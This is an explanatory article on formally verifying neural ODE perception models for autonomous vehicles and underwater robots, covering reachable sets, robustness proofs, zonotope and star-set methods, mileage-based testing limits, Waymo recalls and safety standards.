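# Formal safety verification of neural ODE perception models for autonomous vehicles and underwater robots

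## What is a neural ODE, and what would it mean to prove one safe?

A neural ordinary differential equation, or neural ODE, is a machine-learning model that computes its output by solving a differential equation containing a trained neural network. It changes its input continuously over a set length of time and returns the final value, whereas an ordinary neural network passes its input through a fixed stack of layers. Researchers use neural ODEs to classify images, fit time series and imitate physical systems. A small body of work applies them to the perception software of vehicles and underwater robots, which recognises what cameras and other sensors pick up.

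Formal verification is the attempt to prove mathematically that a system meets a stated requirement in every case the requirement covers. For a neural ODE, the requirement is usually that every input in one specified set produces an output in another. Such a proof covers infinitely many inputs at once, but it doesn't apply to inputs outside the first set, and it guarantees only that the output lies in the second.

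### From a differential equation to a model

An ordinary differential equation gives the rate at which a quantity changes as a function of its present value:

dx/dt = f(x), with x(0) = u.

Here x is the state, which may be a single number or a list of thousands, and u is the state at time zero. The function f, called the vector field, assigns a direction and a speed to every state. A solution is a path that starts at u and always moves with the velocity f assigns to its current state. The flow Φ maps a time t and a starting state u to Φ(t, u), the point the path has reached at time t.

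When x is a single number and f(x) = −x, the state shrinks towards zero at a rate equal to its own size, and the flow has an exact formula, Φ(t, u) = u·e^(−t). After one unit of time, every starting value has shrunk to e^(−1), or about 0.368, times its original size.

In a neural ODE, f is a neural network. For example, a two-dimensional spiral that is a recurring test case in the verification literature uses f(x) = W₂ tanh(W₁x + b₁) + b₂, with ten hidden neurons. The W's and b's are learned weights and offsets, and tanh is an S-shaped function that maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. A vector field like this generally has no formula for its flow, so a numerical solver computes the path in small steps.

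Chen, Rubanova and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, gave the model its present form, though Sayed, Meyer and Ghazel (2026), in *TNODEV*, the paper behind a recent verification tool, also credit work from 1992. Chen and colleagues started from the residual network, or ResNet, a common image-recognition design in which each block adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it:

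y = u + f(u).

The same expression appears in Euler's method, perhaps the simplest way to solve a differential equation numerically. From the current state x, it moves in a straight line along f(x) for a short time h, arrives at x + h·f(x), and repeats. One step from u with h = 1 gives exactly u + f(u). A stack of residual blocks therefore looks like a crude solver, and Chen and colleagues considered the limit as the layers multiply and the steps shrink, which is the differential equation itself.

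Sayed, Meyer and Ghazel (2025), in *Bridging Neural ODE and ResNet*, use the correspondence between the two models in both directions, comparing the ResNet's output with the neural ODE's flow at time 1. These can differ substantially. With f(x) = −x, a single residual block maps every input u to u − u = 0, while the flow maps it to 0.368u. Ten Euler steps of length 0.1 give a much closer result, 0.349u. A proof about the continuous model therefore does not automatically hold for the discrete one.

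Such a model needs each input to have exactly one output. The classical condition for this is that f is Lipschitz continuous, meaning there is a limit to how fast f can change as the state changes. Chen and colleagues point out that a network meets this condition if it has finite weights and smooth or piecewise-linear activations such as tanh or ReLU. Uniqueness also means that two paths can never merge or cross, so in one dimension the smallest input always gives the smallest output.

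### An image classifier with a differential equation inside

A neural ODE alone cannot classify images, because its output has the same dimension as its input. Given a 784-pixel image, it would return 784 numbers rather than one score per class. Practical classifiers therefore put ordinary layers around the neural ODE. *Reachability Analysis of a General Class of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues, 2022) named this design the general neural ODE, or GNODE, and defined it as any sequence of layers that includes at least one neural ODE.

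One of their classifiers, CNODE-S, has since become a benchmark and is a good example of the layout. It identifies handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images.

- A convolutional layer slides four small filters across the image and produces four maps of 26 by 26 numbers. A normalisation layer rescales these, and a ReLU layer replaces every negative number with zero.
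- A second round of convolution, normalisation and ReLU shrinks the maps to 13 by 13. Laid end to end, they make a list of 676 numbers.
- The neural ODE block takes that list as its starting state and moves it for a fixed time.
- A last layer of weighted sums turns the 676 numbers into ten scores. The digit with the highest score is the prediction.

The block in the middle has a linear vector field, dx/dt = Ax + b, where A is a learned 676 by 676 matrix. It is much easier to analyse than the spiral's tanh network because a linear equation has an exact solution of the form x(T) = Mx(0) + c. Results on this benchmark therefore show how verification handles large states and convolutional layers, but they show very little about how it handles strongly curved flows.

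Manzanas Lopez and colleagues distinguish two uses of a neural ODE. When it replaces a series of layers, as in this classifier, the designer fixes the final time T before training, usually at 1, and only the end state matters. When it models a physical system, the user chooses T and the whole path matters.

### Safety as one set inside another

Let X be the input set, the collection of all inputs for which the property has to hold. The reachable set is the collection of all outputs the model can produce from them at the final time:

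R(X) = { Φ(T, u) : u in X }.

The definition is the same for a general neural ODE, with the whole chain of layers in place of Φ. The safe set S contains the outputs that the specification allows, and the model is safe for X exactly when R(X) ⊆ S, meaning that every reachable output is allowed.

The reachable tube collects every state the model can pass through on the way:

Tube(X) = { Φ(t, u) : u in X, 0 ≤ t ≤ T }.

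Some specifications concern the tube directly. In a cruise-control benchmark that Sayed and colleagues use, the gap to the car in front must stay above a safe distance throughout a five-second manoeuvre, not just at the end. A classifier has no such requirement, but several methods still compute its tube as an intermediate step, because they need bounds on the states before they can bound f over them.

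In the scalar example, let f(x) = −x, let the inputs fill the interval [0.8, 1.2], and let the final time be 1. Since paths never cross, the ends of the input interval map to the ends of the output interval, which are 0.8 × 0.3679 = 0.294 and 1.2 × 0.3679 = 0.441. The reachable set is [0.294, 0.441], and the reachable tube is [0.294, 1.2].

If the specification allows outputs in [0.2, 0.5], the model is safe because the reachable set lies inside that interval. The two multiplications prove this for every input between 0.8 and 1.2. If the safe set is instead [0.3, 0.5], the model is unsafe because the input 0.8 gives 0.294, which is too small. Only inputs below about 0.8155, less than 4 per cent of the interval, violate the specification, but it must hold for every input.

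The upper end is 0.44146 before rounding, so the interval [0.294, 0.441] leaves out a small range of possible outputs. A tool that must guarantee its answer rounds outward and reports 0.442 as the upper end.

### Why an enclosure, and what it can prove

The example was easy because the flow had a formula and the state had one dimension, but neither is true in general. A nonlinear flow bends a box of inputs into a shape with curved sides, which need not be convex and can't be described by a finite list of corners. *Inner-approximate Reachability Computation via Zonotopic Boundary Analysis* (2024) treats the exact reachable set as usually impossible to compute, especially for nonlinear systems. *Conservative Time Discretization* (Forets and Schilling, 2021) notes that even for linear systems, the problem has no exact solution in general once an outside signal may vary over time, although it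 can be approximated to any desired precision. A linear block without such a signal, like the one in CNODE-S, is an exception because its map Mx + c carries a flat-sided set exactly to another flat-sided set.

For many kinds of system, no algorithm can decide in a finite number of steps whether a given state is reachable, as Althoff, Frehse and Girard (2021) note in their survey, *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis*. *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (2024) proves this for feedback loops in which a ReLU network controls a physical process, even when the process is trivial and the network has fixed depth and just three inputs and outputs. The proof uses the fact that a network fed its own output can simulate a simple computer. This proof doesn't apply to a classifier that runs once and stops, and Althoff and colleagues add that a finite time limit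 sometimes makes the question decidable. For perception models, the practical obstacle is that the set of reachable states is curved and high-dimensional.

Verification tools therefore compute an over-approximation, a simpler set Ω(X) that contains the whole reachable set and usually more:

R(X) ⊆ Ω(X).

If Ω(X) lies inside the safe set, so does R(X), which proves safety. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues call a computed set sound if it contains the output of every input in X, and complete if it also contains no other points. Their method, like most, is sound but incomplete. Soundness makes a "safe" verdict trustworthy, and it excludes methods whose guarantees hold only with high probability.

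An enclosure that extends beyond the safe set proves neither that the model is safe nor that it is unsafe, because the part outside may contain real outputs or only points the model never reaches. In the earlier example, f(x) = −x, someone who didn't know the formula could still observe that the state starts no higher than 1.2, always falls and never passes zero, so its velocity stays between −1.2 and 0. Over one unit of time, an input in [0.8, 1.2] must then end somewhere in [−0.4, 1.2]. This enclosure is sound, but it can't settle either specification. It extends beyond both [0.2, 0.5], for which the model is safe, and [0.3, 0.5], for which it is unsafe.

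A tighter enclosure, say [0.29, 0.45], proves the property for the safe set [0.2, 0.5]. No enclosure, however tight, can prove it for [0.3, 0.5], because a true output lies outside that set. A single output outside the safe set is enough to refute a property. So is an under-approximation, a set that contains only true outputs, if any part of it lies outside the safe set.

Hence the three verdicts that the TNODEV tool of Sayed and colleagues returns:

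- Safe: an enclosure of the outputs fits inside the safe set, so the property holds for every input in X.
- Falsified: the tool has found a particular input whose output breaks the property.
- Unknown: the tool has found neither a proof nor a counterexample within its limits of time and effort.

A "falsified" verdict is based on a simulated path. Standard simulations have some numerical error, so a counterexample that falls just outside the safe set is weaker evidence than one that falls far outside it.

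"Unknown" means that the verifier could not decide, so the system may still be safe. An experiment by Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *NNV3*, the latest version of a verification tool from Vanderbilt University, gives an example. They checked whether an ordinary digit classifier, without a differential equation, would keep its predictions if the weights of one layer were off by up to 0.2 per cent of that layer's range. On 100 test images, their method proved 69 predictions safe and an older method proved 13. Both runs used the same network, images and errors, so the older method left at least 56 safe cases undecided purely because its enclosures were too loose. The remaining 31 may be safe or unsafe.

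### Robustness of a classifier as a safe-set question

For image classifiers, researchers most often try to prove local robustness, which means that small changes to a particular image do not change the predicted class. The input set contains the image and its slightly changed versions, and the safe set contains the outputs that give the same predicted class.

The input set comes from the size of the change. Let x₀ be the clean image and ε a small number. Under an L-infinity perturbation, every pixel may move up or down by at most ε, independently of the others:

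X = { u : |uᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i }.

This is a box with one dimension per pixel, or 784 for an MNIST digit. Sayed and colleagues test with ε equal to half a grey level on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues test changes of up to two grey levels across the whole image, and changes of up to 25.5 levels, a tenth of the scale, confined to 80 pixels.

The safe set comes from the scores. If k is the right class, its score has to be at least as high as that of each rival j:

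S = the intersection, over all j ≠ k, of { x : xₖ ≥ xⱼ }.

Each condition xₖ ≥ xⱼ restricts the scores to a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary. A digit classifier has nine alternatives to any given answer, so its safe set is the overlap of nine half-spaces. Sayed and colleagues' definition counts a tie as safe, but the check in their tool requires a strict lead. This stricter check can make the tool miss a valid proof, but it cannot produce a false one.

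When the enclosure is a box, with a lower and an upper bound for each score, the tool checks robustness by comparing the bounds. Suppose the image shows a 7, the score for 7 is certain to lie between 4.1 and 5.0, and no other digit can score above 3.6. Then the prediction is robust. If the upper bound for the digit 1 were 4.3 instead, the ranges would overlap and the check would be inconclusive. Some altered image might really score 4.2 for a 7 and 4.3 for a 1, or the two scores might always rise and fall together, in which case the overlap is an artefact of bounding them separately.

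Each local robustness proof covers one image and one ε, so certifying fifty images proves nothing about a fifty-first. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues count a classifier as robust on an image if no allowed perturbation changes the label it predicts, even if that label is wrong. Sayed and colleagues also require the clean prediction to be correct.

### How proof differs from tests, attacks and accuracy

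Engineers mostly rely on simulation and testing. Althoff and colleagues describe these methods as good at exposing unforeseen faults but unable to guarantee their absence, since nobody can try every scenario. Forets and Schilling identify three limits of simulating differential equations. A simulation follows only finitely many of the infinitely many possible paths, records each path only at separate moments, and may compute inexact values even at those moments.

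The scalar example illustrates the first of these gaps. With the safe set [0.3, 0.5], the faulty inputs make up just under 4 per cent of the interval, and ten inputs drawn at random will miss all of them about two times in three. In one dimension, a careful tester would find the fault by trying the end points. This approach is impractical for images because a box around an MNIST image has 2⁷⁸⁴ corners, a number with 237 digits, and the worst input for a nonlinear model need not be at a corner.

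An adversarial attack uses the classifier's derivatives, rather than random sampling, to find the direction in which a small change to the input most increases its error. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues recount that earlier robustness studies of neural ODEs compared classifiers under random noise and under one such attack, the fast gradient sign method. A successful attack is conclusive because it produces a counterexample, as a falsified verdict does, but a failed one leaves open whether a stronger attack would have succeeded. Proofs therefore give a lower bound on the number of robust images, and attacks give an upper bound. For example, if a verifier certifies 43 images out of 50 and an attack succeeds on 2, between 43 and 48 images are robust.

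Accuracy, a separate measure, is the share of correct answers on a set of unaltered test images, and ordinary training is meant to raise it. When Chen and colleagues replaced six residual blocks in a small MNIST classifier with a neural ODE, the test error was 0.42 per cent, against 0.41 for the ResNet. The new design learned the task about as well as the old one, but these figures don't measure how either model handles a slightly altered digit.

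A high accuracy does not even predict which model will be easier to certify. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues reported both measures for their classifiers, with 50 randomly chosen images for each robustness test:

| Classifier | Accuracy | Proved robust, all pixels within 2 grey levels | Proved robust, 80 pixels within 25.5 grey levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNODE-S | 97.06% | 43 of 50 | 39 of 50 |
| CNODE-L | 96.02% | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |

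CNODE-L, the larger network, is less accurate than CNODE-S, but its predictions were provably robust on every image tested. The sample was small, at fifty images. The 7 and 11 failures of CNODE-S are cases where robustness was not proved, and a tighter enclosure might still prove it.

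## Why ask for proof about the perception of a vehicle?

A self-driving vehicle collects raw measurements from cameras, radar, sonar or laser scanners. Perception software turns these into objects and labels, such as "pedestrian" or "lane closed", and a planner uses the labels to choose a path for the steering and brakes to follow. The planner usually has no other information about the scene, so if the perception software misses a closure sign, a planner that works correctly can still send the car into the closed road.

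The argument for formal proof is that perception errors reach the controls, and the most dangerous ones may be so rare that testing misses them, so some of the safety evidence should cover every input of a given kind instead of a sample. Vehicle recall records support the first claim, and simple statistics support the second. The conclusion is easier to dispute, because engineers have other ways to look for rare errors and today's proofs cover only small sets of inputs.

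### Perception failures on the road

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, recalled 3,871 vehicles in the summer of 2026 because they could drive at speed into freeway construction zones. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, lists 13 events. Six happened in Phoenix on 11 and 19 April, when cars failed to recognise ramp-closure signs and drove past them into planned roadworks. The other seven happened in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May, when cars drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo said that in the May events the software failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

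From 16 June Waymo installed software that recognised construction zones better and slowed the car when it suspected one, but the problem came back. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes a further recall of 4,488 vehicles after 11 closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November, none of which caused a collision or an injury. At the end of November Waymo was keeping its cars off freeways and still working on a permanent fix. California's Department of Motor Vehicles had already barred the driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, and noted that the new incidents followed corrective actions for the ones in May (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*).

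A second Waymo recall from 2026 looks similar but had a different cause. On 20 April an empty car came to a flooded stretch of a 40-mile-an-hour road. It detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which covers 3,791 vehicles. The perception software detected the hazard, but the car responded wrongly. Even a correct proof that the software always detects such water would not have kept the car out.

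Current proof methods might not have helped even with the construction zones. A local robustness proof starts from an existing image, so it cannot show that a model will recognise an arrangement of cones that nobody thought to include.

### How far would a car have to drive?

The obvious alternative to proof is to drive a lot and count the failures. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, worked out how much driving that would take. Suppose a vehicle fails with probability F in any given mile, independently of every other mile. Its reliability per mile is R = 1 − F, and its chance of driving n miles without a failure is Rⁿ. If that chance is only 5 per cent, then a failure-free run of n miles is evidence, at 95 per cent confidence, that the true failure rate is lower than F. For a general confidence level C, the distance follows from setting Rⁿ equal to 1 − C:

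n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R).

When F is tiny, ln(R) is almost exactly −F, and ln(0.05) is about −3, so at 95 per cent confidence the formula reduces to n ≈ 3/F. To show at that confidence that something happens less than once in a million miles, a fleet has to drive about three million miles without it happening.

American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in the year that Kalra and Paddock used. For that rate, their formula gives 275 million miles. They imagined a test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour. The table shows how far and how long this fleet would have to drive to meet several goals. The first two rows apply their formula to their figures for reported crashes and injuries, and the other three are their own examples.

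| What the fleet has to show, at 95% confidence | Distance | Time for 100 cars |
|---|---|---|
| No more reported crashes than human drivers (190 per 100 million miles), with no crash during the test | 1.6 million miles | 4 weeks |
| No more reported injuries than human drivers (77 per 100 million miles), with no injury during the test | 3.9 million miles | 9 weeks |
| No more deaths than human drivers (1.09 per 100 million miles), with no death during the test | 275 million miles | 12.5 years |
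| Its own death rate, to within 20%, if that rate is about the human one | 8.8 billion miles | 400 years |
| A death rate below the human one, if it is really 20% lower | 5 billion miles | 225 years |

The distances for failure-free tests are minimums. With a single death during the test, the third goal would take about 435 million miles instead of 275 million. Measuring the death rate to within 20 per cent takes so long because that precision requires data on about 96 deaths. A safer car takes longer to assess because the events being counted are rarer.

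The formula treats every mile as a separate trial, which makes a fleet whose cars all run the same software look safer than the evidence supports. Five of Waymo's Phoenix events happened on one day, as did all seven in the Bay Area. A fault that appears only at a certain kind of lane closure can go undetected for millions of miles and then affect every car that passes. Miles on familiar roads provide little evidence about how the cars will handle such a closure.

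The chip maker Nvidia made a similar argument about rare events when it presented its safety-evaluation framework, Halos SAFE. According to Motor1's *Comment prouver qu'une voiture autonome est sûre ?*, the company considers it impractical for any test fleet to demonstrate rates as low as one critical event in tens of millions of hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating a rate of one event in ten million hours would take 30 million failure-free hours, or 34 years of nonstop driving by 100 cars. Nvidia therefore combines simulation, software and hardware tests, road trials and monitoring of cars in service. Engineers can simulate a dangerous scene as often as they like, but only if someone has thought of it.

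### The objection from large fleets

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's fleet, the forerunner of Waymo's, had 55 vehicles and had driven about 1.3 million miles autonomously. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, almost exactly the distance in the third row of the table. The company reports 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 82 per cent fewer crashes with any injury. If fleets can gather evidence like this, a proof about pixels may seem unnecessary.

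A 95 per cent reduction, which Waymo equates to 55 fewer serious crashes, implies about 3 such crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. Chance could plausibly produce a count of 3 when the true average is nearly 9, but is very unlikely to do so when it is 58. Waymo needed far fewer miles than the billions in the table because serious crashes are more common than deaths and the difference was so large. The page combines deaths with serious injuries, so these figures don't establish the death rate on its own.

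An outside study found smaller effects in the same direction. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers, compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles with human driving in four cities. It counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for humans. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports that Waymo's rate was 76 per cent lower in Phoenix, 35 per cent lower in San Francisco and 4 per cent higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

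For a large robotaxi company, then, statistics provide better evidence about ordinary city driving than any existing proof does. Statistics are less informative about rare perception failures. Waymo's human benchmark leaves out freeways, where the construction-zone events happened. Including freeways would not have helped, because the 11 incidents in October and November caused no collision and so would not have raised the crash rate. Yet a regulator judged the behaviour an imminent hazard to the public.

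Software updates weaken the evidence further. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, argues that every update, perhaps weekly, may invalidate earlier experience, as may every change in the surroundings. He adds that human crash rates vary widely with conditions, which lets companies choose a favourable baseline. A new release normally shares most of its code with the last one, so some of the old mileage should carry over, but somebody has to justify how much. If none did, road evidence would be almost impossible to gather, because a company would need some 15,000 cars driving day and night to give each monthly release its own 275 million failure-free miles. Waymo decides beforehand whether a release is safe enough, using a safety case (a structured argument supported by test results and other evidence) rather than its crash record.

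A proof about a neural network has the same weakness, because it applies to one set of learned weights and no longer applies once the developer retrains the model. But the developer can repeat the proof on a computer before the new version leaves the laboratory.

### Trains, ferries and underwater robots

Few operators can log hundreds of millions of miles, as Waymo can. The doctoral project behind the most direct work on neural ODE perception targets autonomous trains, underwater vehicles and urban ferries, according to Université Gustave Eiffel's *Formal verification of neural ODE for safety evaluation in autonomous vehicles*. These vehicles operate in small numbers, and any two may differ in sensors, routes and software.

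The rule of three applies to hours as well as miles. An underwater robot running continuously for a year would log 8,760 hours. If its perception never failed, the operator could claim, at 95 per cent confidence, a rate below one failure in about 2,900 hours. Ten ferries running twelve hours a day for a year without a perception failure would support a claim of one in about 14,600 hours. Whether such a rate is good enough depends on the consequences of a failure. It could be ample for a survey robot that might lose a day's data, but it is poor for a ferry that has to notice a kayak.

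In AIhub's interview *Formal verification for safety evaluation of autonomous vehicles* (2026), Sayed, who is carrying out the doctoral project, said that none of the industrial partners and robot operators he had spoken to in safety-critical fields was willing to use even small AI functions. They were reluctant because their machines work near people or critical infrastructure. He hopes that formal guarantees would change their minds. His account relies on private conversations and gives no names or numbers, and Waymo's thousands of cars show that the reluctance is not universal. Still, his account is plausible for companies that could never collect statistics comparable to Waymo's.

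### What the rules ask for

As of late 2026, none of the main standards for automated road vehicles requires a formal proof about a learned perception model. They all require the developer to build a reasoned argument and choose suitable evidence for it.

ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the system is not good enough for the situation, such as when a working camera and working software misread a scene. Developers must look for the conditions that trigger such errors, test known scenarios, and argue that the remaining risk from unknown ones is acceptable. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) extends this approach to AI components and covers matters such as training data and monitoring after release. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products that Koopman led the drafting of, requires a safety case but lets the developer choose the methods. A proof can serve as evidence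 under all three standards, but none requires one.

The European Union's AI Act affects vehicles mostly indirectly. It exempts cars, railway systems and ships' equipment, which already have their own safety laws, from most of its direct obligations for high-risk AI. Instead, the European Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws. These requirements include an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness but do not mention formal proof.

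Rail has the longest tradition of proof. EN 50128, the 2011 European standard for railway control software, listed formal proof as "highly recommended" at its two highest safety levels, and engineers have used such methods on driverless metro lines since the 1990s. They applied these methods to hand-written logic, such as the rule that two trains may never occupy the same section of track. That logic can be specified exactly, but nobody can write down exactly which pixel patterns show a person on the line. At every safety level above the lowest, EN 50128 also advised against using artificial intelligence to correct faults. EN 50716 replaced the standard in 2023.

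The International Maritime Organization's code for autonomous surface ships sets goals for what a ship must be able to do and lets the designer decide how to meet them. The code is voluntary in its first version, does not require formal proof and does not cover underwater robots. In 2023, DNV, a classification society that certifies ships, published a recommended practice for AI-enabled systems. It also relies on claims supported by evidence and does not require proof.

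California regulators, for example, will review the state's freeway ban once Waymo supplies evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, CBS News reports. The condition does not specify what form the evidence should take.

### Why use a neural ODE for perception?

Proving properties of perception is a separate goal from using neural ODEs, and most vehicles use ordinary networks. The best reason to choose a neural ODE is that it can handle data that arrives at uneven intervals. A standard recurrent network updates its state once per measurement and has no built-in way to account for the time between measurements. A neural ODE can integrate its equation over the exact length of each gap, which suits a vehicle whose sensors run at different rates or sometimes drop out.

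In their 2018 paper, Chen and colleagues tested the idea on noisy points from two-dimensional spirals. When the models were given only 30 of 100 points, the neural ODE's prediction error was 0.16 and the recurrent network's was 0.39. With all 100 points, the errors were closer, at 0.13 and 0.18. In *On the Verification of Neural ODEs with Stochastic Guarantees*, Gruenbacher, Hasani and colleagues (2020) also describe neural ODEs as considerably efficient on time series.

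Another common argument for neural ODEs is that they save memory. Training an ordinary deep network requires storing every layer's output, because the training algorithm later works backwards through the layers. Chen and colleagues showed how to recover this information by solving a second differential equation backwards in time, so that memory use stays constant however many steps the solver takes. This helps during training but does little for the vehicle, since any network in operation can discard one layer's output once the next layer has used it.

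A neural ODE can also use fewer learned weights, because it reuses one vector field throughout its path. In the MNIST experiment, Chen and colleagues' neural ODE had 0.22 million parameters and the matching ResNet had 0.60 million. However, the solver may have to evaluate the vector field many times for each input. If it adapts its step size, the number of evaluations also varies between inputs, which is awkward for a vehicle that needs an answer by a fixed deadline.

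Accuracy on images is a weaker argument for neural ODEs. Sayed (2026) writes in *Formal Verification of Neural ODE for Safety Evaluation in Autonomous Vehicles* that neural ODEs have outperformed classical neural networks in image recognition, but gives no figures. The MNIST results do not support this claim when the comparison is with a more modern network, the ResNet. The neural ODE had an error of 0.42 per cent, misreading one more digit than the ResNet in a test set of 10,000. It did do better than an older design in the same table, a plain network with one hidden layer and 0.24 million parameters, which had an error of 1.60 per cent. It also did better than the ResNet per parameter. But MNIST is an easy test, and near-equal scores on it reveal little about performance on images from a road or the sea.

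Gruenbacher and colleagues caution that neural ODEs do not necessarily outperform other deep models. The differential equation also limits what a neural ODE can represent, which is another reason not to assume better performance. Because its paths cannot cross, a one-dimensional neural ODE cannot send −1 to 1 and 1 to −1, while a residual block can do so with f(u) = −2u. Designers can get around this restriction by adding dimensions or ordinary layers.

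Gruenbacher and colleagues instead value access to the theory of differential equations, including established results on stability and control. Mathematicians and control engineers had been computing bounds on the solutions of such equations for decades before anyone put a neural network inside one. For now, though, a developer who only wants a provably robust classifier for still images, such as an underwater robot's images of plankton, can more easily verify an ordinary network. Sayed explains in the AIhub interview that he began by linking neural ODEs to ResNets largely because verification tools for neural ODEs were lacking, while some already existed for ordinary networks. Verifying a neural ODE makes more sense when the developer has another reason to use one, above all when the data arrive at irregular intervals.

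## How do zonotopes and star sets enclose every output?

A verification tool has to store each enclosure as a finite list of numbers, and the shape it uses limits how tight the enclosure can be. A box needs only two numbers per coordinate, but it can't represent that two coordinates rise and fall together. Zonotopes and star sets can, and most deterministic tools for neural ODEs use one or both.

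### Two ways to describe a set

A zonotope has a centre c and a list of vectors g₁ to gₚ, called generators:

Z = { c + β₁g₁ + … + βₚgₚ : −1 ≤ βᵢ ≤ 1 for every i }.

For example, let c = (2, 1), g₁ = (1, 0) and g₂ = (0.5, 0.5). The zonotope is a parallelogram of area 2 with corners at (0.5, 0.5), (2.5, 0.5), (3.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 1.5). The smallest box around it is [0.5, 3.5] × [0.5, 1.5], which has area 3, so a third of the box lies outside the parallelogram.

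Two operations on zonotopes are exact and take little computation. To apply a matrix M, the tool multiplies the centre and every generator by M. To add two zonotopes, it adds their centres and joins their lists of generators. However, a zonotope is always symmetric about its centre, so it can't represent a triangle or most of the sets left after part of a zonotope is cut off.

A star set also has a centre and a list of vectors, but its coefficients may obey any set of linear inequalities. Tumlin and colleagues write it as

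Θ = { c + α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ : Pα ≤ q },

where the matrix P and the vector q hold the inequalities. With the same centre and vectors as before, and with each α between −1 and 1, this is the same parallelogram. Suppose the tool now needs only the points whose first coordinate is at most 2. That condition is 2 + α₁ + 0.5α₂ ≤ 2, or α₁ + 0.5α₂ ≤ 0, so the tool adds one inequality and changes nothing else. The result is a trapezium with corners at (0.5, 0.5), (2, 0.5), (2, 1.5) and (1.5, 1.5), which no zonotope can match.

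*NNV* (2020), the paper on the first version of Vanderbilt's tool, explains that linear maps and cuts of this kind are easier to compute for star sets than for ordinary polyhedra. However, finding the largest value of a coordinate in a star set requires solving a small optimisation problem called a linear programme, while for a zonotope the tool only has to add up absolute values.

ReLU layers need such cuts because ReLU keeps positive inputs unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. If a neuron's input x can range from −1 to 3, the exact method cuts the star set into two at x = 0. With k such neurons, it can produce up to 2ᵏ star sets. The approximate method keeps a single star set and adds a variable y for the neuron's output, with y ≥ 0, y ≥ x and y ≤ 0.75(x + 1). These inequalities describe a triangle that contains the graph of ReLU over this range, along with some points that ReLU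 never produces.

### One time step in CORA

CORA is a MATLAB toolbox from the Technical University of Munich that computes reachable sets for differential equations of many kinds. It treats a neural ODE as one more smooth vector field. Its basic method for nonlinear systems goes back to Althoff, Stursberg and Buss (2008), in *Reachability Analysis of Nonlinear Systems with Uncertain Parameters using Conservative Linearization*. Althoff, Kochdumper and colleagues, in *Manual v2026*, describe the current procedure, which for zonotopes amounts to the following for each short step of length h:

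1. Linearise. Near a chosen point x*, the tool writes f(x) = f(x*) + A(x − x*) + e, where A is the Jacobian at x* and e is the linearisation error.
2. Guess a bound on e. The error depends on how far the states move during the step, and their movement depends on the error, so the tool has to start from a guess.
3. Propagate. The linear part has an exact solution, which multiplies the generators by the matrix exponential e^(Ah). The tool adds a set for the guessed error. It also encloses all the states between the start and the end of the step.
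4. Check the guess. Taylor's theorem gives |eᵢ| ≤ ½ γᵀHᵢγ, where γ holds the largest distance from x* in each coordinate and Hᵢ holds the largest absolute second derivatives of fᵢ. If this bound exceeds the guess, the tool enlarges the guess and repeats the propagation. Otherwise it accepts the step and recomputes the set with the smaller bound.
5. Reduce the number of generators, if the list has grown too long.

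A one-dimensional example shows why the guess is legitimate. Let f(x) = −tanh(x), let the states fill [0.4, 0.6], and let the step last 0.1. At x* = 0.5, the field has value −0.462 and slope −0.786. Suppose the guessed error bound is ±0.01. Then no state can leave [0.36, 0.6] during the step, so γ is at most 0.14. The second derivative of tanh is at most 0.77 in size, so the error is at most ½ × 0.77 × 0.14², or about 0.0075. This is within the guessed bound of ±0.01, so the guess was safe.

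The linear equation moves the centre from 0.5 to 0.4556 and shrinks the half-width from 0.1 to 0.0925. The error adds 0.0008 to the half-width, which makes the enclosure [0.3623, 0.5489]. The original equation in this example has an exact solution, and the true reachable set is [0.3636, 0.5482].

The error bound grows with the square of the set's size, so halving a wide set cuts the bound to roughly a quarter. If enlarging the guess several times doesn't help, CORA splits the set in two and follows both parts. Computing the bound requires second derivatives, so the method suits tanh networks better than ReLU networks, whose derivative jumps.

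In n dimensions, the error from each step can add n new generators. CORA therefore caps the ratio of generators to dimensions and replaces the surplus generators with a simpler set that contains their combined effect. Enclosing the parallelogram above in a box, for instance, would increase the area from 2 to 3.

In 2008, Althoff and colleagues measured how computation time grows with dimension on a chain of water tanks. A hundred time steps took 18 seconds for 6 tanks and 704 seconds for 30, so five times the dimension took 39 times as long. That growth is far from exponential, but the example is a mild one because each tank's level depends directly on few others, whereas a neural vector field usually couples every state to every other. They also warned that the method could get stuck on highly nonlinear systems, such as chaotic ones.

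### The wrapping effect

At each time step, the tool must propagate every point in the previous enclosure, including points the system can't reach, and then enclose the result in a new shape that adds more unreachable points. This build-up is called the wrapping effect.

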